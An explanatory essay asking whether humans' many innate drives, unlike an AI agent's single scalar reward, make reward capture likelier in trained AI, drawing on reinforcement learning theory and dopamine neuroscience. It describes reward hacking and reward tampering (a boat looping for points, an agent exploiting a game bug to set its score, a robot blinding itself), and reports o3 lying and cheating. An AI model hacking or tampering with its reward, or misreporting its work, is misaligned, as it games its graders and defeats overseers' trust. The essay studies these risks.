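# Many innate drives and one scalar reward: does the difference make reward capture more or less likely in trained AI?

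## What does it mean to say that humans have many drives and AI agents one reward?

Several motives act on a person at once. Someone offered heroin at a party may also be hungry, tired and afraid of losing friends, and each of these pulls them towards something other than the drug. A program that learns a video game by trial and error usually receives one number after each attempt, its score, and the actions that raised the score become more frequent. Its training has no separate signal that works like hunger or the fear of losing friends.

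Some AI safety researchers have drawn conclusions from the contrast between humans' many drives and an AI agent's single reward. A drug, or an electrode in the brain, can trigger a person's reward signals without any of the useful things that normally trigger them. Many people have tried such drugs and still go to work. If that is because they have other motives, a program with only one motive may lack this protection and might end up doing little except faking its own score. Whether this follows depends on a few machine learning terms whose technical meanings differ from their everyday ones.

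### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns from scores for its own behaviour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy example that shows all the parts. An agent walks around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. One corner of the grid is a goal area. At each time step the agent receives

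$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the learning loop in general form. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, then observes the new state and a reward. At first the agent on the grid moves more or less at random. Occasionally a diamond slides into the goal area, the reward goes up, and the learning algorithm makes the moves just before that more likely. "Reward" here means a signal that a learning process uses to make the behaviour that preceded it more or less likely, and the agent need not feel anything when it receives one.

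What the agent ends up with is a policy, the learned rule by which it chooses its actions. A scrap of a policy might be "if there is a diamond to the right and the goal area lies beyond it, walk right". Many agents also learn a value function, which is a prediction of future reward. The square behind a diamond pays nothing in itself, but it is a good place to stand, and a trained agent will give it a high value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of starting in state $s_0$ and following policy $\pi$ as the expected sum of the rewards to come,

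$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways things might go. The best policy is the one that makes this quantity largest. The difference between reward and value matters for drugs as well as for diamonds. A person who turns down heroin because of what it would do to her marriage is acting on a prediction, since nothing has happened to the marriage yet.

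The reward on the grid is a scalar, a single number given at each step or episode. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab, a cognitive science group at New York University, compare it to a school grade, which is higher for better work but doesn't show how to answer any particular question. The notes describe the feedback in reinforcement learning as "almost universally" of this kind. A vector reward instead keeps a separate number for each objective. With two diamonds and one rock in the goal area, the scalar is 1 and the vector is (2, 1). One diamond and no rock also gives a scalar of 1, so an agent that receives only the scalar cannot distinguish the two situations by reward.

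When the agent is a language model, the reward often comes from a grader, which is any test, model or person that scores the output. For example, a grader can be a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests and returns the share it passed.

One number may look like a crude way to describe a goal, but there is a theory behind it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, on which any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither confirms nor refutes this, and instead works out the conditions that goals have to satisfy for it to hold. (David Silver and colleagues went further in 2021 and proposed that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence.)

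### Innate drives

Innate drives, the sources of reward or punishment that evolution built in, are the nearest thing animals have to a programmer's reward function. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists hunger, thirst, avoiding pain, reproduction and following social norms among the things a biological agent has to satisfy. A reward channel is a separately computed source of reward, and these channels can be fine-grained. For salt alone, the paper cites taste receptors, internal signals that accompany swallowing and digestion, and detectors that track the concentration of the blood.

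Hunger and thirst are homeostatic drives, which measure distance from a set point. Their reward shrinks as the need is met, so the tenth slice of bread is less rewarding than the first. In a game, by contrast, the thousandth point usually adds as much reward as the first.

Learned preferences and reproductive success are easy to mistake for innate drives. Most of what people want in daily life, such as a promotion or a particular restaurant, is a learned preference that grew out of the drives. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but as Vamplew and colleagues stress, the animal does not receive it as a reward. The animal is rewarded by the pleasure of sex or of contact with its young, and offspring tend to follow.

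### Reward hacking, wireheading and capture

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains it through King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up, so it makes messes to clean. In a real case from the same year, a program playing a boat-racing game earned reward for picking up items along the track. It learned to skid in an endless circle collecting them and never finished the course (The Next Web, 2021).

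The Next Web files the boat under "wireheading", and many people use the word that loosely. It is worth keeping for something narrower: interfering with the reward signal itself, or with the inputs it is computed from, instead of doing what it was meant to reward. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering and exclude the mere gaming of a reward function. By that standard the boat was hacking its reward and not wireheading, because the item counter worked just as its designers had written it. (The word "wireheading" recalls the electrodes through which laboratory rats stimulated their own brains.)

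Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can capture its reward. The first is to change the reward function. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. The second is to corrupt the information that the function receives, as when a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess shuts off its vision. Humans have rough counterparts of both. Tomasik (2014) gives the example of artificial sweetener, which the taste system cannot recognise as fake, while drugs mimic the pleasure signal deeper in the system.

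Neither word specifies how much of the agent's life is affected, which is what matters for this question. In partial capture, a hijacked signal drives some of the agent's behaviour and other aims drive the rest. Someone who smokes on every break but otherwise looks after job and family is partly captured. In wholesale capture, nearly everything the agent does serves the hijacked signal. People can come close to this. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents* describes "Dave", a composite of patients whom Mir-Montazeri met as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. He began using drugs at fourteen, mostly heroin, and became homeless. He repeatedly came home in tears to ask to sleep on the couch, then left a few days later with whatever money and valuables he could carry. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner regard such patients as approximate single-minded optimisers, since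 food, sex and old friends lose their appeal and even affection becomes a means of getting the drug.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. Humans have many reward channels.
2. Before a hijacked channel can take over a person's behaviour, it has to outbid the others.
3. Most AI agents get a single scalar reward.
4. So once that scalar is captured, nothing is left to outbid it.

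"Outbid" is a metaphor from auctions. A person who spends the evening on the drug gives up dinner, sleep and the good opinion of friends, each of which has its own predicted reward. The person chooses the drug only if its predicted reward is higher than those of the alternatives. It must be higher again the next evening, when the person is hungrier and more tired.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, relies on the same second premise and conclusion in *Reward button alignment*, but there the reward capture is deliberate. He considers a plan, which he calls terrible, to control an AI by wiring its reward function to a physical button and pressing the button in return for work. He compares this to getting a person addicted to a drug. A few presses update the value function, and from then on the AI makes plans to get more. Any other part of the reward function, such as a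 reward for curiosity, has to be small enough not to "outvote" the button, and the safest course is to switch the other sources off altogether. One reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so an AI might come to resent its button. Byrnes replied that the wish to quit comes from people's many other innate drives, and that an AI without such drives would have no source for it.

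Amodei and colleagues make a similar point without mentioning drives. They write that once an agent has found an easy way to get high reward by hacking, it will not be inclined to stop. If reward is a single number, it is hard to see why it would, since boredom and satiety would be present only if the designer had built them into that number.

### Two conclusions that are easy to run together

People draw two different conclusions from this, and one of them needs much less support than the other.

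The weaker conclusion is that human resistance to wireheading is poor evidence about AI. It answers the common reassurance that, since most people don't spend their lives on drugs even though they could, a clever machine probably won't spend its existence on a fake score. If people resist because they have competing drives, and the machine has none, the reassurance fails. That doesn't make capture in AI more likely than the other evidence suggests. Similarly, suppose a compound proves harmless in mice, but mice turn out to break it down with an enzyme that people lack. The mouse trial is then poor evidence about people, but it doesn't follow that the compound is poisonous.

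The stronger conclusion, that AI is more prone to capture than humans are, requires all the premises to be true and the remaining differences between people and machines not to cancel the effect. Tomasik describes one difference that might cancel it, in an argument he calls speculative. An agent that judges the plan "rewrite my reward" by its present goals will see that the plan sets those goals back, and will refuse, whether it has one goal or many. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner point to a difference that makes matters worse for AI: addiction dulls the mind, which limits the damage an addict can do, while a machine that earns illicit reward has no such limit by default. But this affects how bad capture would be more than how likely it is, and it would hold whether the machine had one reward or twenty.

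The weaker conclusion is also a problem for people who cite addiction as a warning. If human motivation is too different from an AI's for human restraint to be reassuring about AI, then Dave's case should not be alarming about AI either, at least not directly. The natural reply is that the drug overrode all of Dave's competing drives, so an agent without such drives should be captured more easily. That may be right, but it assumes the stronger conclusion, that competing drives protect against capture and that lacking them makes an agent more vulnerable.

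### Where the argument can fail

The contrast between the first and third premises depends on human drives staying separate in some way that matters, and they may not. Hunger and fear could begin as different signals and still meet at a summation point, where the brain combines its channels into one signal for learning or choice. At the last stage, something like a single number would then steer a person too. Vamplew and colleagues, who argue for multiple objectives, allow that a region of the prefrontal cortex may represent value in a "common currency", though the weight given to each objective shifts as the animal gets hungry or thirsty.

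Much also depends on whether a hijack affects one part of the reward or the total. Tomasik writes a parent's goals as a weighted sum, with the parent's own happiness at full weight and each child's at half. He then considers the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies a perfectly happy illusion. On Tomasik's account, people refuse it because it satisfies only the first term and leaves the children without a parent. But the whole sum is one number, and a device that overwrote it would give full reward whatever happened to the children. Similarly, an agent whose artificial reward has several parts might fool one part or change the sum.

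The third premise is a claim about engineering practice, but the number of rewards depends on where one counts them. If graders add points for correct answers and subtract points for rudeness, they compute two rewards, but the learning algorithm receives only the combined score. Designers can also choose to use several rewards. Amodei and colleagues suggested this as a defence against hacking, with the rewards combined by taking the average, the minimum or a quantile, but they cautioned that some bad behaviour might still score well on all of them.

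Finally, the trained agent may not pursue reward at all. The equations of reinforcement learning describe what the training procedure pushes towards. They don't show that the resulting agent is reward-seeking, meaning that it has reward, or a high score from the grader, as a goal that guides its choices. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent which plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but that this is generally not "maximize the reward signal". Capture could still happen without such a goal if the agent stumbled on a hack during training and the algorithm reinforced it. But if the agent is supposed to set out to seize its own reward, the fourth step needs reward-seeking.

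The timing of reward complicates this further. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objected to people describing lying and cheating by o3, an OpenAI language model, as reward hacking. The examples came from ordinary use after training, when the model was receiving no reinforcement-learning reward. He wrote that the model might have learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded during training, but that nobody had shown this.

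## Does the human brain keep its drives separate or combine them into one signal?

Hunger, thirst and pain start in different parts of the nervous system, but the brain has to combine them somehow because the body can't act on all of them at once. Neuroscientists disagree about how early this happens and how much information about each drive is kept. The brain might merge its drives into a single number before learning from them, or it might learn about food, water and social contact separately and weigh them against each other only when it has to choose.

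### Where the drives begin

Many bodily needs have their own circuits in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain. Arinel and Abdelaal (2025), in *The gut and heart's role in reward processing*, describe how ghrelin, a gut hormone, acts on neurons in the arcuate nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. These neurons release peptides that promote eating. As the animal takes in calories, ghrelin falls and other gut hormones rise to signal fullness. Thirst involves other neurons. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Bases* that stimulating particular hypothalamic neurons can make an animal drink within seconds, even if it has already drunk its fill. Mating depends on another region, the medial preoptic area.

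Pain signals take different routes, mostly from nerve endings through the spinal cord to the brainstem. Even the gut has separate nerve pathways for good and bad food. Some cells in its lining signal through the vagus nerve, which links the internal organs to the brainstem, and lead an animal to prefer the flavour it has just tasted. Others signal through spinal nerves and lead it to avoid that flavour.

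A single meal also involves more than one reward. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Weber, Yee and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal which keeps food rewarding arises during digestion, below awareness. On this view, taste is an earlier stand-in that helps the animal learn, and artificial sweetener would trigger the stand-in without the later signal. *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) describes how an animal learns to avoid a food if illness follows it, and to value its flavour more if usable energy follows.

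Not every need has its own innate reward, though. An animal short of a particular vitamin may have no innate taste for it, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. It seems instead to learn to prefer whatever flavour it ate some time before it began to feel better.

Byrnes extends the list to social life. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he proposes that the brain has a reward function that covers pain, eating when hungry and "dozens of other things". He gives most attention to a term he calls Approval Reward, which fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. It is rewarding when the other person seems to feel good and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad. The effect then spreads to times when the other person is absent and one only imagines what they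 would think. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day, and he uses it to explain how people manage to save up for a car that is months away, since they immediately feel proud of saving.

Byrnes's account is a theory. He describes the hypothalamic cells behind it as hypothesised and says that nobody has established all the details of how Approval Reward works in humans. In his theory, many sources feed one reward function, so someone could accept every term on his list and still hold that the brain adds them up.

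### Dopamine as a single score

The best-known candidate for a place where the brain might combine its drives into one signal is a group of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, many of them in the ventral tegmental area. According to the standard theory, their firing encodes a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets juice worth 10 units. The first time, the monkey expects nothing, so the error is 10 − 0 = +10 and the neurons fire in a burst. If each error moves the prediction halfway to the outcome, the prediction becomes 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, while the errors shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5. After many rounds, the juice causes hardly any error, and the burst comes at the light instead, because the monkey can't predict the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about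 −10 and the firing drops below its usual rate.

The general formula is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(x') - V(x).$$

Here $r$ is the reward at this moment, $V(x)$ is the value function's prediction for the current situation, $V(x')$ is its prediction for the next one, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dopamine neurons send this error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The error strengthens or weakens the connections there that hold the predictions.

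The error $\delta$ is a scalar. If the monkey expects juice worth 10 and gets a piece of banana worth 10, the error is zero, and nothing in the signal distinguishes food from drink. An animal that learned only from this signal would have much the same problem as the agent on the grid, which could not tell one diamond from two diamonds and a rock.

After decades of recording single neurons in monkeys, Schultz (2015) defends roughly the single-signal view in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*. He describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex. On his account, the signal tracks utility, the worth of a reward to the individual animal, which can incorporate risk, delay, effort and social interaction. A 2019 review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, also describes the prediction-error response as stereotyped,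 varying across neurons in only one scalar parameter.

The brain's wiring gives this view some support. Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* that the hypothalamus signals needs such as hunger and fatigue through projections to reward-sensitive systems, including the dopamine neurons. Some theorists have therefore called these neurons a "reward retina". Signals from fat and sugar also converge. According to *Gut microbes participate in food preference alterations during obesity*, fat acts through the vagus nerve, while sugar acts mainly through its own metabolism in the gut and a sensor in the vein that leads to the liver. Both raise dopamine in the striatum, and together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the brain combines the two signals but does not simply add them.

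Work from 2026 suggests that one bodily route can affect several rewards at once. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* reports that vagal signals from the gut gate the activity of the dopamine system and scale how strongly both food and drugs reinforce behaviour. The effects of vagal signals can differ between the two sides of the body, however. A review from June 2026, *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, describes experiments in which animals worked to stimulate right-side vagal neurons serving the upper gut, but not left-side ones. Stimulating the right-side neurons also raised dopamine in the striatum.

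### Trading one reward against another

Economists often model choice as if people gave each option a value on one scale and picked the highest. Many neuroscientists think the brain literally does this, and they call the scale a common currency. Levy and Glimcher argued for this view in a 2012 review. Imaging studies find several regions whose activity rises with the value a person puts on an option, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the ventral striatum. The common currency is supposed to cover drawbacks such as effort and delay as well as goods.

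These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, as Hayden and Niv point out in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. A region that becomes more active when someone sees a favourite snack might be tracking attention, vigour or the plan to reach for it, since all of these also increase with value.

It is stronger evidence of a combined signal if the brain can add two rewards together. In the 1990s Conover and Shizgal let rats choose between sucrose solution and electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which rats will work hard to get. The two rewards competed for the rats' choices, but they also summed, so a package of both was worth more than either alone. Suppose the sucrose is worth 4 units and a weak pulse 5. A rat that adds them should prefer the package to a stronger pulse worth 7, even though that pulse is worth more than either part. Adding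 the rewards requires common units, even though the stimulation had no taste and met no bodily need.

A later experiment with mice, reported in *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, shows that the exchange rate changes with hunger. The mice could drink from a bottle of sucrose or from a bottle of sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, which also triggered laser stimulation of the brain. Mice with free access to food chose sucrose 19.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% after a fast. Nesfatin-1, a peptide that reduces appetite, lowered the fasted mice's share to 31.7%. Fasting nearly doubled licks for sweetener with stimulation and increased licks for sucrose about eightfold.

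Stimulation does not make everything more attractive, though. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* reports that mice repeatedly visited a port to activate a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. Activating these neurons made the mice drink more sucrose but did not get them to drink bitter quinine. This fits poorly with the idea that stimulation adds a fixed bonus to any taste, unless the bonus was too small to outweigh the quinine's bitterness.

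These experiments all show that the brain has combined different rewards by the time the animal acts, but they can't show that it learned from a single number. A shopper could keep separate notes on each shop's price, quality and distance, combine them only when deciding where to go, and still trade one off against another consistently. To find out whether the brain also keeps separate records, we have to look at the signals it learns from.

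### Dopamine neurons that respond differently

The dopamine signal is less uniform than the classical theory implies. When animals move through surroundings more complex than the light and juice spout of simple experiments, different dopamine neurons respond to different things. One recent explanation is the feature-specific model, which *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* summarises and partly supports. In this model, each dopamine neuron computes its own prediction error from only some features of the situation, depending on its inputs. One neuron might use what the animal sees, and another how far it has moved down a corridor.

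Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite these feature-specific errors as a challenge to the assumption that reward in the brain is scalar. But the features are parts of the situation, such as corridors and pictures, rather than drives. Neurons could respond very differently to these features and still all receive the same reward, and in the recordings behind the model, their responses were more alike at the moment of reward. Hamidi and Deacon also cite Weber and colleagues as evidence of several independent bodily pathways upstream of dopamine. Such pathways would be expected whether the brain keeps its drives separate or combines them, since combining them also requires several inputs. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that having many drives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward.

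Recordings from macaques suggest that non-specific and feature-specific prediction errors may coexist. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* finds neurons in four frontal and striatal areas that signal errors tied to particular features of what the animal was looking at. On average, these signals appeared shortly after the non-specific ones.

Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number of drops in a reward or its flavour. The neurons fired more after extra drops, as the classical theory predicts, but also after a change of flavour. If a rat likes both flavours equally, a pure value signal should show no error when the flavour changes. A 2025 review, *The curious case of dopaminergic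 prediction errors and learning associative information*, also treats dopamine as carrying information beyond value. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, go further and argue that dopamine in one part of the ventral striatum tracks how much an event stands out, whether good or bad, and merely looks like a prediction error in some settings.

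Two flavours can satisfy the same hunger, so none of this shows that the brain keeps its drives separate. Studies of rewards that meet different needs are more relevant. Millidge and colleagues cite one in which experimenters put food or water directly into the stomach. Food and water raised the background firing of separate groups of dopamine neurons, and a neuron's response to food did not predict its response to water. Other work found distinct but overlapping groups for food and social rewards. The division is much clearer in fruit flies, which have different dopamine neurons for sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli.

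Anatomy is another reason to doubt that dopamine broadcasts the same signal everywhere. Although dopamine spreads through the fluid between cells, Millidge and colleagues point out that its concentration is probably high enough to activate receptors only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of the release site. The branches of a single dopamine neuron cover on average 2.7% of the striatum on their side of the brain. Different regions could therefore receive different errors.

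### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv suspect that the brain makes many choices without computing a common-currency value, meaning a number that an option has in its own right and that can be compared with the number for any other good. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need such numbers, because they can take the orange if they are very thirsty and the car if they have to get somewhere. When the options are close, people can spend more time choosing between two brands of tuna than the difference in price could justify, which would be strange if the brain routinely put time and money on one scale.

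People's choices also show patterns that fixed values would rule out, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. People also give different answers when asked in different ways what something is worth to them, which led the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic to propose that people construct preferences when asked for them. Simple rules can reproduce many such patterns. With the "priority heuristic", which doesn't require an overall value at any step, a person compares the options on one dimension and moves on to the next only if that doesn't decide the choice.

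Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn action policies directly instead of assigning values to options. On this view, a monkey that has repeatedly got juice by looking left becomes more likely to look left, without storing how much the juice is worth.

This would remove one supposed summation point but leave the other largely untouched, because a single dopamine signal could still train a policy that contains no values. Hayden and Niv allow that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. They also distinguish the worth of a good from the value function of reinforcement learning, and they grant that reinforcement learning models in a sense presuppose a common currency, because those models add rewards of different types. They note, however, that some algorithms can work by only comparing the available options.

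### One learned value for each kind of reward

Millidge and colleagues propose the Reward Bases model, in which the brain learns about its drives separately but still reaches one decision. The model addresses a problem with the standard theory, in which a learner stores a single value for each situation. That value doesn't record which need the situation met, so when the learner's needs change, it has to revisit the situation to learn the new value.

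The model first splits reward into types, such as food and water, and weights each by the current need for it:

$$r(x) = \sum_i m_i\, r_i(x).$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the amount of reward of type $i$ in situation $x$, and $m_i$ is the strength of the matching drive, for example how hungry the animal is. The animal then learns a separate value function $V_i$ for each type, using a separate prediction error,

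$$\delta_i = r_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x).$$

This is the classical formula with one kind of reward in place of the total. Only when the animal needs an overall value does it combine the parts, using its needs at that moment:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x).$$

Suppose a rat has learned that the left arm of a maze leads to 10 units of food and the right arm to 10 units of water. It is hungry and barely thirsty, so it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2. The left arm is therefore worth 10 and the right arm 2. After a large dry meal the weights are reversed, so the left arm is worth 2 and the right arm 10, and the rat turns right without learning anything new. A rat with a single stored value for each arm would keep going left until enough disappointing trips had lowered that arm's value. But if the weights never changed, the two rats would compute the same totals and behave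 the same way.

Millidge and colleagues had to modify this separation to fit other data. Fish that first encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than fish that first encountered it while full did, which suggests that need affects learning as well as choice. In the modified model, the current need multiplies each prediction error, so a hungry animal learns faster about food.

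To test whether dopamine neurons distinguish types of reward, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from an experiment by Lak and colleagues. A monkey saw one of five pictures, each of which predicted a certain amount of juice or banana. If dopamine neurons carried only value, a neuron that responded strongly to the picture for the largest juice reward should also respond strongly to the picture for the largest banana reward, because the monkey's earlier choices had shown that these were its two favourite rewards. But the correlation between the two responses across neurons was slightly negative and close to zero. One neuron fired below its normal rate in response to the picture for the large piece of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward.

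In 7 of the 19 dopamine neurons, the response to value depended significantly on the type of reward. With a 5% threshold for each neuron, chance alone should produce about one. But the activity of all 19 rose with value, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the juice and banana errors. These results rule out both a perfectly uniform signal and a neat division into food and drink neurons. A simulated network could still learn the right separate values from such mixed signals. The sample is tiny and comes from one animal, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. Lak and colleagues had originally used the same 19 neurons as evidence that dopamine encodes subjective value on a common scale.

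The behavioural evidence for separate learning is stronger. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled sweet liquid and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Salt had never been rewarding to them, so a single stored value for the lever would have kept them away. A model that predicts salt separately can produce the switch just by changing the weight on that prediction. This explanation requires that evolution has equipped the animal to track salt, which Millidge and colleagues assume.

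Dopamine itself can shift just as quickly. In another experiment, rats could press levers for food or sucrose, and before some sessions they were allowed to eat their fill of one of them. When the lever for that reward appeared, the dopamine response in the ventral striatum was already lower on the first trial, before the rats had received any of it from the lever. The model reproduces this drop, but its match to the exact size of the response is weaker evidence for the model because Millidge and colleagues chose the weights to fit the data.

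Both results are evidence against a learner with one fixed value for each situation, but methods other than Reward Bases could also explain them. A rat that plans ahead could remember that the lever brings salt and work out that salt is now desirable. Another method, the successor representation, stores how often each situation leads to every other and can recompute values when rewards change. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, it did about as well as Reward Bases but had to store 1,296 numbers instead of 108. Millidge and colleagues find these alternatives less plausible for basic needs, partly because researchers think such methods rely on the cortex, and fruit flies adjust to hunger and thirst without one.

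It is well established that reward in the brain has many sources and that these converge at least partly, both on dopamine neurons and in choice. Researchers disagree about how complete the convergence is. Schultz's global signal would combine the drives before learning, while Hayden and Niv doubt that choice usually needs a common scale. The Reward Bases model falls between these views, since it keeps separate values but then adds them together. If this model is roughly right, the brain does sum its drives, but at a later stage than in most artificial agents, which receive only the total and learn from that. A person would learn about food and water at least partly separately, then add the values using weights that change at every meal.

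## If many drives can be added into one number, what difference remains?

A programmer can turn any list of drives into a single reward by giving each drive a weight and adding up the results. If a meal counts for 3 and a friend's approval for 2, dinner with a friend gives a reward of 5, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from that total. So the number of drives can't by itself distinguish people from machines. Any difference that matters for capture must come from how the drives combine, or from what the agent can still find out about each drive after they are combined.

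*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives a more general reason not to count terms. It treats the numbers in a reward function as notation for the ranking of behaviour they produce. On this view, a reward function with twenty terms expresses the same goal as one with a single term if both rank all behaviour in the same order.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) rely on the same kind of addition in *Reward is enough*, where they write that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Their main argument is that even a simple reward can produce complicated behaviour in a complicated enough environment. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Their engineering example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1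 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together because they all helped it win.

Silver and colleagues also prefer scalar reward because they consider it the general case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that it is the special case, since a scalar is just a vector with one entry. This part of the dispute is partly about words. Anyone with a fixed rule for combining the entries of a vector can turn it into a scalar. (Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, once told Vamplew and his colleagues that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".)

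A single scalar reward could give pain a large weight as soon as it starts and give hunger a weight that grows through the day. So Vamplew and colleagues are also unconvincing when they argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. Their argument about fixed weights is better.

### What a fixed weighted sum cannot do

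Suppose an animal can spend the day in a field with 10 units of food and no water, a pond with 10 units of water and no food, or a marsh with 4 units of each. If food has a weight of $w$ and water a weight of $1-w$, with neither weight below zero, the field scores $10w$, the pond $10(1-w)$ and the marsh 4. One of the weights must be at least a half, so either the field or the pond scores at least 5, and the marsh never scores highest.

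Another rule scores each place by the need it meets least. The field and the pond score 0 and the marsh scores 4, so the animal goes to the marsh. That is the right choice for an animal that needs some food and some water every day.

The marsh loses under every weighting because it lies below the straight line between the field and the pond. If it had 6 units of each, it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it. In Vamplew and colleagues' terms, the marsh is in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every objective.

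This doesn't yet show that scalar reward is insufficient, because the programmer could set the reward to the lower of the two amounts. The rewards would then be 0, 0 and 4, each of them a single number. But this method fails when food and water arrive at different times. If the animal eats 4 units in the morning and drinks 4 in the afternoon, the lower amount is 0 both times, so the animal gets no reward for a good day. The programmer would have to keep running totals outside the agent and give the reward in the evening.

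Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe the drawbacks of this in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Learning is slow because reward is rare. The agent also has to see the running totals to choose well in an unpredictable environment, since whether it should look for water depends on how much it has already drunk. If the agent must see the totals anyway, they argue, it might as well learn from them directly. They concede that learning from vectors generally takes more computation and that its algorithms are less mature.

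An animal that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the field and the pond averages 5 units of food and 5 of water, more of each than it would get at the marsh. Tossing the coin is better if the animal can store what it finds, but the marsh is better if a day without water kills it. An agent that receives only the evening's number can learn to maximise the average of the daily scores, which favours the marsh, but not the score of the averages, which favours the coin. An agent that receives separate totals for food and water could maximise either.

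### Rewards that shrink as needs are met

Fixed weights are a poor description of hunger in any case, because food is worth less to an animal that has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into the reward itself. They describe the body by a list of levels $h_i$, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point $h_i^*$. The total drive is a distance from the set points,

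$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m},$$

where $n$ and $m$ control the shape of the distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive,

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

The simplest example has $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, so that $D$ is a sum of squares. Suppose an animal has a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 1, and each meal lowers its hunger by 1.

| | Hunger | Thirst | Drive $D$ | Reward |
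|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | |
| After one meal | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| After two meals | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| After three meals | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| After four meals | −1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 |

The fourth meal takes the animal past its set point, so it gives a negative reward. A drink that lowers thirst by 1 would give a reward of 1 at any stage. The animal therefore does best to eat twice. After that, another meal and a drink are worth the same, and once the animal is full it should drink. The learning algorithm receives a single number throughout, yet the animal gets full and switches to its other need. If every meal gave a reward of 3 and every drink gave 1, it would keep eating.

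Unlike simple points, the formula also gives an agent no incentive to cause a problem so that it can fix it. The hypothetical office robot that got reward for each mess it cleaned up could get more by making messes to clean. If its reward were the fall in the amount of mess, it would lose as much by making a mess as it gained by cleaning it up. For the same reason, an animal can't increase its total reward by starving itself to enjoy its dinner more, and that total is capped because $D$ can't fall below zero.

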